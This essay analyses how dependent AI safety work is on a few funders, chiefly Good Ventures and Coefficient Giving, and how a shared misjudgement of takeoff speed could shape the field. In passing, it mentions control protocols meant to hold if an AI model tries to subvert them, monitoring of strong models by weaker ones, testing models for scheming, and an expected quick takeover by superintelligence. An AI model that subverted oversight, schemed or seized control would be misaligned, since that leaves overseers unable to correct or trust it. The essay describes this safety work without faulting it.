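# Dependence on a few funders in AI safety, and the risk of a shared error about takeoff

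## Who pays for AI safety work, and what is meant by takeoff

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. It includes experiments on AI models, tests for dangerous abilities, legislative proposals, and courses that bring new people into the field. AI companies pay for a good part of it through their own safety teams, and some governments run their own institutes. Research groups, think tanks and training programmes outside companies and government depend largely on philanthropy. Much of that money comes from one foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

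Funders of AI safety work have to guess when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve after that. People in the field call this improvement takeoff.

### What takeoff means

Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to AI that far surpasses them (superintelligence). A fast takeoff lasts months or less and leaves little time to react. A slow takeoff lasts years, with stages that people can see and respond to.

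The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, finds both endpoints of the definition hard to pin down and proposes tracking progress in physical technology instead. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the question would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

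On the fast view, AI that automates AI research sets off a feedback loop and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while the physical world looks much as it did before. Technologies that would have taken people centuries then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop also needs chips, factories and robots, so it speeds up more gradually, and outsiders notice physical signs of it earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the catastrophic risk expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research.

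In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed in terms of economic output. Under his definition, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano's arithmetic in a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a slow takeoff in this sense can still be quick. His example assumes that AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output doubles from 2 to 4 in the year when AI output rises from 1 to 3. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so total output rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes that a full doubling. The takeoff barely counts as slow, although AI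 output has gone from about an eightieth of human output to three times human output in five years.

If AI output grows a little faster than that, the takeoff counts as fast. Christiano first put the probability of fast takeoff, by this test, at about 30%. In the later reply he put it at 40 to 50%, with almost all of that on worlds close to the boundary. So two people can disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow while expecting nearly the same events.

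Timelines are separate estimates of when powerful AI arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Someone can expect AGI by 2028 followed by a ten-year takeoff, or no AGI until 2045 followed by a three-month takeoff. Specialists disagree about whether later arrival makes a slower takeoff more or less likely, so takeoff speed can't simply be inferred from a timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) ties later arrival to slower takeoff for two reasons. Improvements in software feed back faster than improvements in chip design or chip production, and AI will probably automate the fast loops first. Also, if each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, both arrival and takeoff take longer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues nearly the reverse. Only a handful of companies lead the field today, so they can probably coordinate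 more easily now than later, and companies that coordinate can go through takeoff more slowly. Both arguments could be right, because the first is about technology and the second is about politics.

Speed also differs from discontinuity, which means a sudden jump in AI abilities rather than a steady rise. Much of the literature uses "slow takeoff" for any takeoff without jumps, however long it takes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which is continuous but still steep. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

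A smooth takeoff may even be faster than a sudden one. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that if progress is smooth, AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas a sudden jump tends to mean that nobody seriously used AI for AI research until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Using "fast" and "slow" only for calendar time is clearer.

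A takeoff view is the set of probabilities that a person or institution gives to fast and slow takeoff, together with the strategy based on those probabilities. Davidson published his probabilities in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* while at Open Philanthropy. Assuming AGI by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten years. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of the intellectual tasks in the world economy. When he measured from the point where AI could do 20% of AI research instead, the chance of a takeoff of under three years fell from 50% to 30%, although he expected the same events. These figures date from 2023 and are only an example.

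### Why it matters to a budget

Safety work takes time to mature, and the time available is the wait before takeoff plus the length of takeoff. Suppose a new researcher needs four years of training to be useful. If takeoff begins in two years and lasts six months, a training grant made today comes too late. If the same takeoff lasts five years, the researcher is ready with three years left. If takeoff is ten years away, the grant is worthwhile even when takeoff is fast.

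A funder who expects a fast takeoff soon will favour work that can be finished before takeoff begins, such as safety methods that work on today's systems and emergency plans that companies or officials could carry out without further research. Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy has funded, works on such methods, including protocols that should hold even if an AI model tries to subvert them. A funder who expects a slow takeoff has more reason to pay for new institutions, legislation and recruitment. Forethought, which sorts strategies by timelines rather than takeoff speed, lists several that take years to produce results: outreach to school and university students, support for candidates for junior political office who may later hold senior positions, and building an AI safety community in China.

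The choice also affects how much money to hold back. In a slow takeoff, there may be a long period when AI systems do research at a human level and remain under human control. A funder could then hire as many AI researchers as it could pay for, without the delay of finding and training people, so savings would be very valuable. In a fast takeoff, that period might end before funders could spend their savings.

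Much work is useful either way. Research that prepares for an early arrival of AGI also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI comes late. Tests of what a new model can do help both emergency planners and legislators. Some methods are hard to classify. Funders can already pay for work on using weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones, but Forethought expects this method to work less well if abilities rise quickly. A different view of takeoff would therefore change part of the field's portfolio (all the work its money pays for, seen as bets on different futures) but leave much of it unchanged.

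### From the owner of the money to the grantee

In May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, totalling $2,381,609, to AI Safety Support for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which provides workshops and a mentor to people new to safety research. "Recommended" is the accurate word because Open Philanthropy's staff chose grants and other bodies generally paid for them.

The largest of those bodies was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had no full-time staff when it published *How do we decide what to fund?*, and it relied on two advisers, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, across all causes from malaria to AI. Its grants in other areas of its own interest came to about $4 million.

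An investigator at the adviser, often the programme officer responsible for that field, takes up the proposal. The investigator and the applicant discuss the planned activities, budget, likely difficulties and the results they hope for. Open Philanthropy said this stage usually took one to three months, but could take as little as a week for a small or urgent grant or a familiar organisation. Once the adviser has conditionally approved the grant, a grants team checks for legal restrictions, and Coefficient Giving sends a formal recommendation to the body that will pay.

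Programme officers have had real freedom in choosing grants. Under the rule in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, up to 40% of an officer's portfolio could be grants that senior staff were not persuaded of, as long as senior staff could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Another 10% needed only basic checks against risk to the organisation. An older version of the rule, from Open Philanthropy, has "Holden and Cari" in place of "senior staff", meaning Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, and Cari Tuna. In 2015, according to GiveWell's *Attachment C Open Phil roles and responsibilities*, staff did the research, and Good Ventures reviewed it and made the decision.

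Tuna describes a less hands-on role today. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she recalls that for years she didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI, and that she came round partly by seeing the evidence of AI progress and partly by trusting them. She now puts great weight on letting the people with the deepest understanding set direction. Here the owner of the money is plainly not the decision-maker, the person or body that chooses the grants. A single grantmaker can also direct large sums. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

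The owners remain involved, though. Tuna chairs the boards of the two organisations that employ most of Coefficient Giving's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both. Good Ventures also turns down some recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions outstanding opportunities that the foundation chose not to pursue, and gives conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example of a poor fit. The staff's view of takeoff probably matters most in choosing among the grants the owners are willing to fund.

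### Legal forms, and the main funders

Good Ventures is a private foundation, a charity that is typically funded by one family or company and makes grants to others. Private foundations and public charities both come under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The law restricts their lobbying, but donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation can lobby far more freely, but its donors get no deduction. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor the deduction immediately and has no deadline for paying the money out. In a pooled fund, many donors give their money to one manager or committee, who picks the grants. In regranting, a donor gives each of several chosen individuals a budget, and they make grants on their own judgement.

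You can't tell from any of these forms how many people are thinking about the choice of grants. *Our Structure* lists a public charity, a 501(c)(4) fund, donor-advised funds and Good Ventures among the bodies that award the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. The same staff advises all of them.

The main sources of money and advice outside the AI companies' own safety teams are these:

- Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and Coefficient Giving's main source of money.
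- Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026, and it advises dozens of other donors.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, independently of Coefficient Giving.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a pooled fund that also makes its own choices.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and recruits temporary grantmakers to help choose.
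- The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors and makes mostly small grants.
- Manifund is an online platform for regranting and for direct gifts to projects.
- The Future of Life Institute makes grants and campaigns on AI policy.
- Governments pay through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
- The OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's founders and staff, hold wealth that depends on AI companies; a stock market listing by Anthropic could free a great deal of it for giving.

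These funders' opinions are not fully independent. Coefficient Giving refers donors to Longview and to the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and it has supported many of the groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. It also acknowledges that it makes mistakes which other funders could correct. It says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research, and that it was glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some grants in that area. Coefficient Giving had time to catch up, but an error about takeoff might be discovered only when there was no time left to correct it. It therefore matters how much of the field would share the error if one institution were wrong about takeoff.

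## How concentrated the funding is

A field can depend on one donor to supply most of its money, one team to choose most of its grants, or one funder to cover most of a typical grantee's budget. These shares can differ a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 had two donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and twelve people recommending grants. At Coefficient Giving, a single staff advises dozens of donors.

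### One funder's share of the money

The most familiar estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, who wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2025) that Good Ventures provided more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding. Todd had just recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and knew the market well, but he didn't publish a full count. He first posted the estimate in December 2024, so it describes the field as it was then.

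Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and the rationalist community around LessWrong. In the same post, Todd guessed that such groups had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. If so, Good Ventures' share was probably closer to three quarters than to a half.

A later count suggests the same. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give in 2026. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving comes from its public grant lists, but many of the other figures come from job advertisements, funders' round totals or guesses.

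| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons (a new platform shared by several funders) | 0 | 45 |
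| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

The 72% figure for 2025 is fairly reliable. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that lowers its share to 67%, but the public lists also miss some of its AI grants. The other rows have similar problems. For example, the table counts all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of it went to AI. Corrections of this size leave Coefficient Giving with roughly two thirds to three quarters of the listed money.

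The 54% for 2026 is much less certain. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed only about $287 million in grants for the year. Manifund knows of three large grants that the lists omit: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These bring the total to about $527 million, a little over half of the expected $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. If its grants are excluded, Coefficient Giving's expected share is 62%.

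The estimate for Longview depends heavily on the method. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reached about $354 million by doubling the growth in Longview's published total over half a year, $177 million. By November the forecast was $200 million, based on a hiring page that Longview had since taken down. If the November table used the July figure, Coefficient Giving's share would be 50%. Its share for 2026 is therefore somewhere between a half and two thirds, and nobody will know exactly where until the grants are public.

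Coefficient Giving's expected share falls because other funders expect to grow faster, not because it is shrinking. Most of those funders aren't new. In July the bulletin's compiler observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from new funders. In September 2026 one new funder, the German investor Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year, closed in August and was succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund.

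Open Philanthropy's share of funding has also changed suddenly before. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which drew on grant databases, Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, committed about $32 million between February and August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. Open Philanthropy accounted for 62% of the four funders' total. FTX went bankrupt in November, and some of its promised grants may never have reached their recipients. Excluding the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's share was 86%.

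### Philanthropy, or all spending on safety

The shares above are of philanthropic funding only. Counting government grants and the AI companies' spending on their own research would make the total larger and Good Ventures' share smaller.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that academic research not paid for by the main safety funders received roughly $11 million in 2023. Most of this came from a US National Science Foundation programme, but Open Philanthropy, one of those funders, contributed a quarter of the programme's money. The overview also estimates that four AI companies spent roughly $32 million on safety research that year, with a range of $19–54 million. This figure is the probable number of safety researchers multiplied by about twice their salary, to allow for overheads.

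Combining these figures with the 2022 grants mixes two years, so the resulting shares are only rough. Open Philanthropy accounts for 62% of the money from the four philanthropic funds, 57% when academic money is included, and 46% when company money is added as well.

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the $566 million in philanthropic funding in the table for 2025. Its share of all spending would fall below half if governments, companies and funders missing from the table together spent more than $252 million, and below a quarter at about $1.07 billion. The overview assumed that each safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic costs $600,000 a year, so $252 million would pay for 420 of them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, though a commenter thought the analysis undercounted the field.

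The right total depends on the question. Philanthropy alone is the one to use for judging how much grantees depend on one funder, because a think tank can't pay its staff with the money Anthropic spends on its own researchers. The total should include companies and governments when the question is how much of the world's safety work would suffer if Good Ventures misjudged takeoff. Some spending is hard to classify as either philanthropy or company spending. In October 2026, NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. Including it, spread evenly over the five years, would lower Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 share by only about one percentage point.

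Larger databases don't show conclusively how concentrated the funding is. Manifund also runs one called Trace, in which an AI system assigns most of the cause labels and the compilers guess totals for funders that don't report. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a similar count for effective altruism as a whole, suggested that most of the relevant money might come from grantmakers that nobody thinks to include. That is more likely in global health than in AI safety, because large aid programmes existed long before effective altruism. In AI safety, the obvious candidates for omitted funders are universities and companies.

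### How many equal funders this amounts to

A single percentage leaves out how the rest of the money is spread. Economists who study markets use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the fraction of funding that comes from the first funder, s₂ the fraction from the second, and so on. H is also the probability that two dollars picked at random come from the same funder. If n funders all give the same amount, H is 1/n. For any set of shares, 1/H is therefore the number of equal funders that would give the same H.

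Suppose five funders in a hypothetical field have shares of 60%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.405. One divided by 0.405 is about 2.5, so funding in this field is about as concentrated as if it came from two and a half equal funders.

The figures in the table give a concentration index of about 0.54 for 2025, which is equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size. The forecasts for 2026 give an index of 0.33, equivalent to 3.0 equal funders. The four funders of 2022 were equivalent to 2.1 equal funders, and this number falls to 1.3 when FTX drops out.

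The result depends almost entirely on the largest funder's share, because squaring the shares makes small ones count for very little. In 2025 seven institutions gave the other 28% of the money. If thousands of small donors had given it instead, the number of equal funders would have risen only from 1.8 to 1.9. If the seven had merged into one, the number would have fallen to 1.7.

This calculation treats each funder as fully independent. Funders who hold the same view of takeoff for the same reasons should count for less, so 3.0 is probably too high an estimate for 2026.

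### Why there are fewer decision-makers than donors

The number of donors can also be misleading when many of them take the same advice. In another invented example, twenty donors each give 5% of a field's money, so the index by donor is 0.05, equivalent to twenty equal funders. If twelve of them follow one adviser's recommendations and the other eight choose for themselves, the adviser directs 60% of the money. The index by decision-maker is then 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal funders. This arrangement is common in AI safety.

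In October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. But according to TNW, the roughly $7 billion it has directed since 2014 came overwhelmingly from the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna. If Coefficient Giving recruits more donors, the field would have more sources of money, but not necessarily more people choosing the grants.

Donors advised by Coefficient Giving can refuse its recommendations, which it tailors to each donor's interests. It also generally prefers advising donors separately to pooling their money. But donors can only accept or refuse what someone shows them, and an adviser who thinks a kind of work will come too late to matter may never suggest it. Twenty advised donors therefore provide more independent judgment than one decision-maker, but probably much less than twenty donors deciding independently.

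Some arrangements let many people allocate one donor's money. Of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The fund also gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each for faster grants between rounds. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, and its donors also include Tallinn and Moskovitz. Because Moskovitz helps fund both, their money is less independent of Good Ventures than their names suggest, but they add a good deal of variety in who picks the grants.

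Most rows in Manifund's table are institutions that choose or recommend grants, so the 72% and 54% are closer to shares by decision-maker than by donor. The 54% rises only to 56% if Coefficient Giving's billion dollars is combined with Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons.

### How much grantees depend on one funder

Todd wrote that Good Ventures often provided 80% of the funding for organisations able to get money from it, and he called this an extreme degree of centralisation. He published no list of budgets, so the figure is an insider's impression of what is common, but it fits the other numbers. If one funder supplies 72% of all grant money, its share of grantees' grant income averages 72%, weighted by grantee size. If a tenth of the money goes to groups that this funder doesn't support, its average share among the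 rest is 72 divided by 90, or 80%.

Individual cases vary widely:

- At the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, Good Ventures accounted for $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in grants that US tax filings record for 2023–24, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. That is 71%, though gifts from individuals don't appear in these records. Another $2.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whose choice it was.
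- BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and now makes grants as well, had raised $71 million in total by September 2026. Manifund lists a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, which is 36% of that. The true share is higher, because Coefficient Giving has since handed BlueDot one of its own grant programmes, with money to run it.
- METR, which tests what AI models can do, hadn't received Open Philanthropy money recently when Todd wrote, and had enough from elsewhere for the short term.

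Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group caps Good Ventures at half its budget, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The cap also makes losses larger, because when another donor withdraws a dollar, the group has to give up a dollar from Good Ventures as well or exceed its cap.

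In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, proposed a harder test of concentration: whether anyone else could become the grantee's majority funder if the main funder left. He thinks nobody could for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. A percentage alone can't show this, because the size of the budget matters too. A group that gets 80% of a $200,000 budget from Good Ventures could find another majority funder among several institutions, and even some individuals. The same percentage is far more dangerous for a large organisation.

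Redwood Research, for example, has a grant of more than $70 million over two years. That is at least $35 million a year, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. Longview's total that year was about $60 million, so it could have covered that amount only by dropping a large part of its other work. By 2026, the OpenAI Foundation and a much larger Longview may be able to replace a grant of that size, if their forecasts hold and they want to.

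The Center for AI Safety had received $9.2 million from Good Ventures in two grants, but by the time Todd wrote, it was no longer receiving money from Open Philanthropy. The organisation survived, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it only $1.1 million, plus $1.6 million for its political arm. Todd thought both could have used more.

A single grantee that lost its grant might find another funder, but if Coefficient Giving left the field, all its grantees would be looking for money at once. In 2025 the other funders in the table gave a total of $157 million, compared with Coefficient Giving's $409 million. Even on the forecasts for 2026, they would have $852 million to replace Coefficient Giving's billion, and they would still have their own grantees to support.

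A few organisations can raise money outside philanthropy. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, received early funding from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund's regrantors. Manifund estimates in *Regranting in 2026* that the public benefit corporation that grew out of Apollo has since raised about $20 million from investors. Raising money this way works for a group with services to sell to AI companies, but it would be much harder for a think tank that advises governments on regulating those companies or a programme that trains students for free.

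## How a funder's view of takeoff shapes what gets done

A grantee that gets most of its budget from one funder has a strong reason to pay attention to that funder's opinions. The funder's view of takeoff can affect grantees directly, when it turns down a proposal or asks for a different one, or indirectly, by influencing what people propose, who enters the field and which forecasts everyone reads. Coefficient Giving has documented some of these effects on its own grants fairly well, but nearly all of that evidence concerns timelines rather than how fast advanced AI improves once it arrives.

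### Choosing grants and asking for proposals

The clearest case of a forecast affecting a grant decision is from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's main line of research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years. This forecast was one of several reasons Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, a third of the annual sum it had considered. The forecast was about when transformative AI would arrive and which technique would produce it. A forecast about the speed of takeoff could affect a decision in the same way, but no published grant write-up gives as clear an example.

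Forecasts now also affect the size and pace of grants. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives two reasons for growing quickly: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a large amount of new philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training, slightly more than in all of 2025.

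To move that fast, it cut back its review of grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. This gives each grantmaker's view more weight. The portfolio may become more varied if grantmakers disagree about takeoff, but if they all make the same assumption, fewer people will have a chance to question it.

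A call for proposals influences a field before anyone applies. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving, which expected to spend $10–30 million on proposals about global health in a world that AI has significantly transformed. Suggested topics included how health funders should change their priorities and cost-effectiveness methods, and how poorer countries could adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets. Coefficient Giving didn't want proposals for new AI health tools. A forecast about AI thus steered research in a field where most people have had no reason to think about takeoff. Someone who expects AI to change little in the next decade would have had trouble writing a competitive application.

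Coefficient Giving has also closed an open call for applications because of its timelines. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they answer applications, renew past grants and create new organisations by finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping the project start. As their timelines shortened, they put more effort into creating organisations, because many gaps had attracted no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed the call. The projects they wanted included a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for verifying compliance with an agreement about AI.

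This change probably gives the funder's view of the future more influence. Under an open call, someone who expects a different kind of takeoff can send in an idea that hasn't occurred to the staff. When the staff start from their own list of gaps, what they include depends on the future they expect. They say that shorter timelines changed how they work. Their beliefs about takeoff speed may also have affected which gaps they saw, but this is only an inference, since they published no probabilities with the list.

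### What applicants think the funder wants

Jack Lewars, the donor adviser whose test of concentration appears above, says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If an organisation drops an idea at that point, it never reaches a grantmaker or appears in a grant database. Lewars doesn't say that any of these conversations were about takeoff, and his fund works in global health. His account is good evidence that grantees try to anticipate the funder's reaction, but not that they anticipate a particular belief about AI.

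They may also guess wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance and policy team at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that most of the explanations he had heard for particular refusals were mistaken. Often, he said, the staff thought the work was good but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter. They had also funded hundreds of people who disagreed with them about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

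A funder open to different views of takeoff can still receive a narrow set of applications. Suppose a funder considers fast and slow takeoff equally likely, but its best-known publications describe a takeoff lasting several years. Ten groups read them, and each sets aside its plan for a takeoff lasting weeks. The funder then receives only proposals suited to a slow takeoff, so its portfolio becomes more one-sided than its beliefs even though it has rejected nothing. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety. A funder could reduce the problem by publishing its probabilities or by inviting proposals that assume a takeoff it considers unlikely.

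### Newcomers, forecasts and departing staff

Training programmes choose who enters the field and who mentors them, so their effects can outlast a research grant. Open Philanthropy didn't restrict its training grants to organisations that shared its researchers' outlook. In June 2018 it recommended $150,000 for a retraining programme at MIRI, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects a very sudden takeoff, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018). MIRI used the money to offer stipends and guidance to programmers considering a move into AI safety. Claire Zabel, who now leads Coefficient Giving's team on short timelines, investigated the grant. It was small, about a sixteenth of what MATS received in May 2024.

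Muehlhauser explained in 2024 why so much of Open Philanthropy's AI funding went to training and basic research. The staff were very uncertain about how large the risks were, which were most worrying, when they might materialise and what would reduce them. They therefore preferred building up people and knowledge to advocating particular measures. This is a sensible hedge against uncertainty about which measures will be needed, but it offers little protection if a fast takeoff begins soon.

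A large funder can also influence other people's views by paying for forecasts. Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote some of the field's most influential ones. Coefficient Giving now pays for much of the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and studies its economics. It recently recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Nothing suggests that the funder dictates Epoch's results, but two funders may both form their takeoff views from the same data and models. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

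Several of Open Philanthropy's best-known thinkers have left and taken their opinions to other organizations. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, also went to Anthropic, where he works on the document describing how its model Claude should behave. Tom Davidson moved to Forethought and Ajeya Cotra to METR. Open Philanthropy also gained influence by funding OpenAI while it was still a nonprofit, which got it a board seat that later went to Helen Toner, as Scott Alexander recalls in remarks collected under the title *Open Philanthropy*.

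These moves are well documented, but their effect on anyone's view of takeoff isn't. Influence also ran the other way. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2016 included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and both had their own views long before Karnofsky joined Anthropic. Showing that staff brought a view from one institution to another would require comparing what their new colleagues believed before and after they arrived. People may also agree because they began in the same circles. Most of the people choosing AI safety grants at the main funders seem to have learned grantmaking within effective altruism or had no earlier grantmaking experience. Two funders that recruit from that group could share an error about takeoff without exchanging staff.

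### Whether Coefficient Giving has had a single takeoff view

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's researchers published a series of related forecasts. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system. She estimated how much computation the training would need by comparing it with several biological quantities, including all the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood and all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. She then projected how quickly hardware prices would fall, algorithms would improve and developers' spending would grow. Her median date was around 2050, and by 2022 she had changed her own median to about 2040. The report didn't estimate the length of takeoff.

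Davidson built on her framework in 2023 to study the takeoff itself. In his model, AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up both software and chip design, while its growing economic value attracts more investment. These effects reinforce each other until AI can do all the work. He gave even odds to a takeoff of under three years.

In his later work at Forethought, he pays more attention to software. In 2025, he and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures use a different starting point from his 2023 estimate, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much he changed his mind. But the researcher behind the funder's best-known takeoff model takes a very rapid software takeoff seriously.

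Karnofsky's 2021 essays, *The Most Important Century*, brought this research to a wider audience. He argued that AI able to automate science and technology could bring about a radically different world within decades. He relied on several lines of evidence, including Cotra's report, and didn't build his own numerical model. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In 2022 he also wrote about what AI companies should do if transformative AI arrived very soon, so he was willing to plan for dates much earlier than his median.

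Alexander describes Davidson's report as the work of an Open Philanthropy school of futurism, which he contrasts with Yudkowsky's school, which expects a superintelligent AI to take over quickly. That seems a fair description of the publications. But Davidson himself gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, so a funder who adopted his probabilities would still have had good reason to pay for some emergency planning.

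The views of the people choosing grants didn't all match the published forecasts either. Muehlhauser has written that there is no single institutional view. His own view since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose most of their power, though he is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account. This is a view about danger, which someone could hold while expecting either kind of takeoff, but it is much closer to Yudkowsky's outlook than a reader of only the 2020 and 2023 reports would guess.

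Coefficient Giving's more recent strategy is mainly about timelines. Zabel's team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different timelines, and the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. The 2026 recruiting post comes closest to discussing takeoff speed. It says that many employees of AI companies expect to fully automate AI research within a year or two, and that thousands of other tasks and jobs would then be automated rapidly. The post gives this as a reason for urgency, but doesn't give a probability or say how spending should differ between fast and slow takeoffs.

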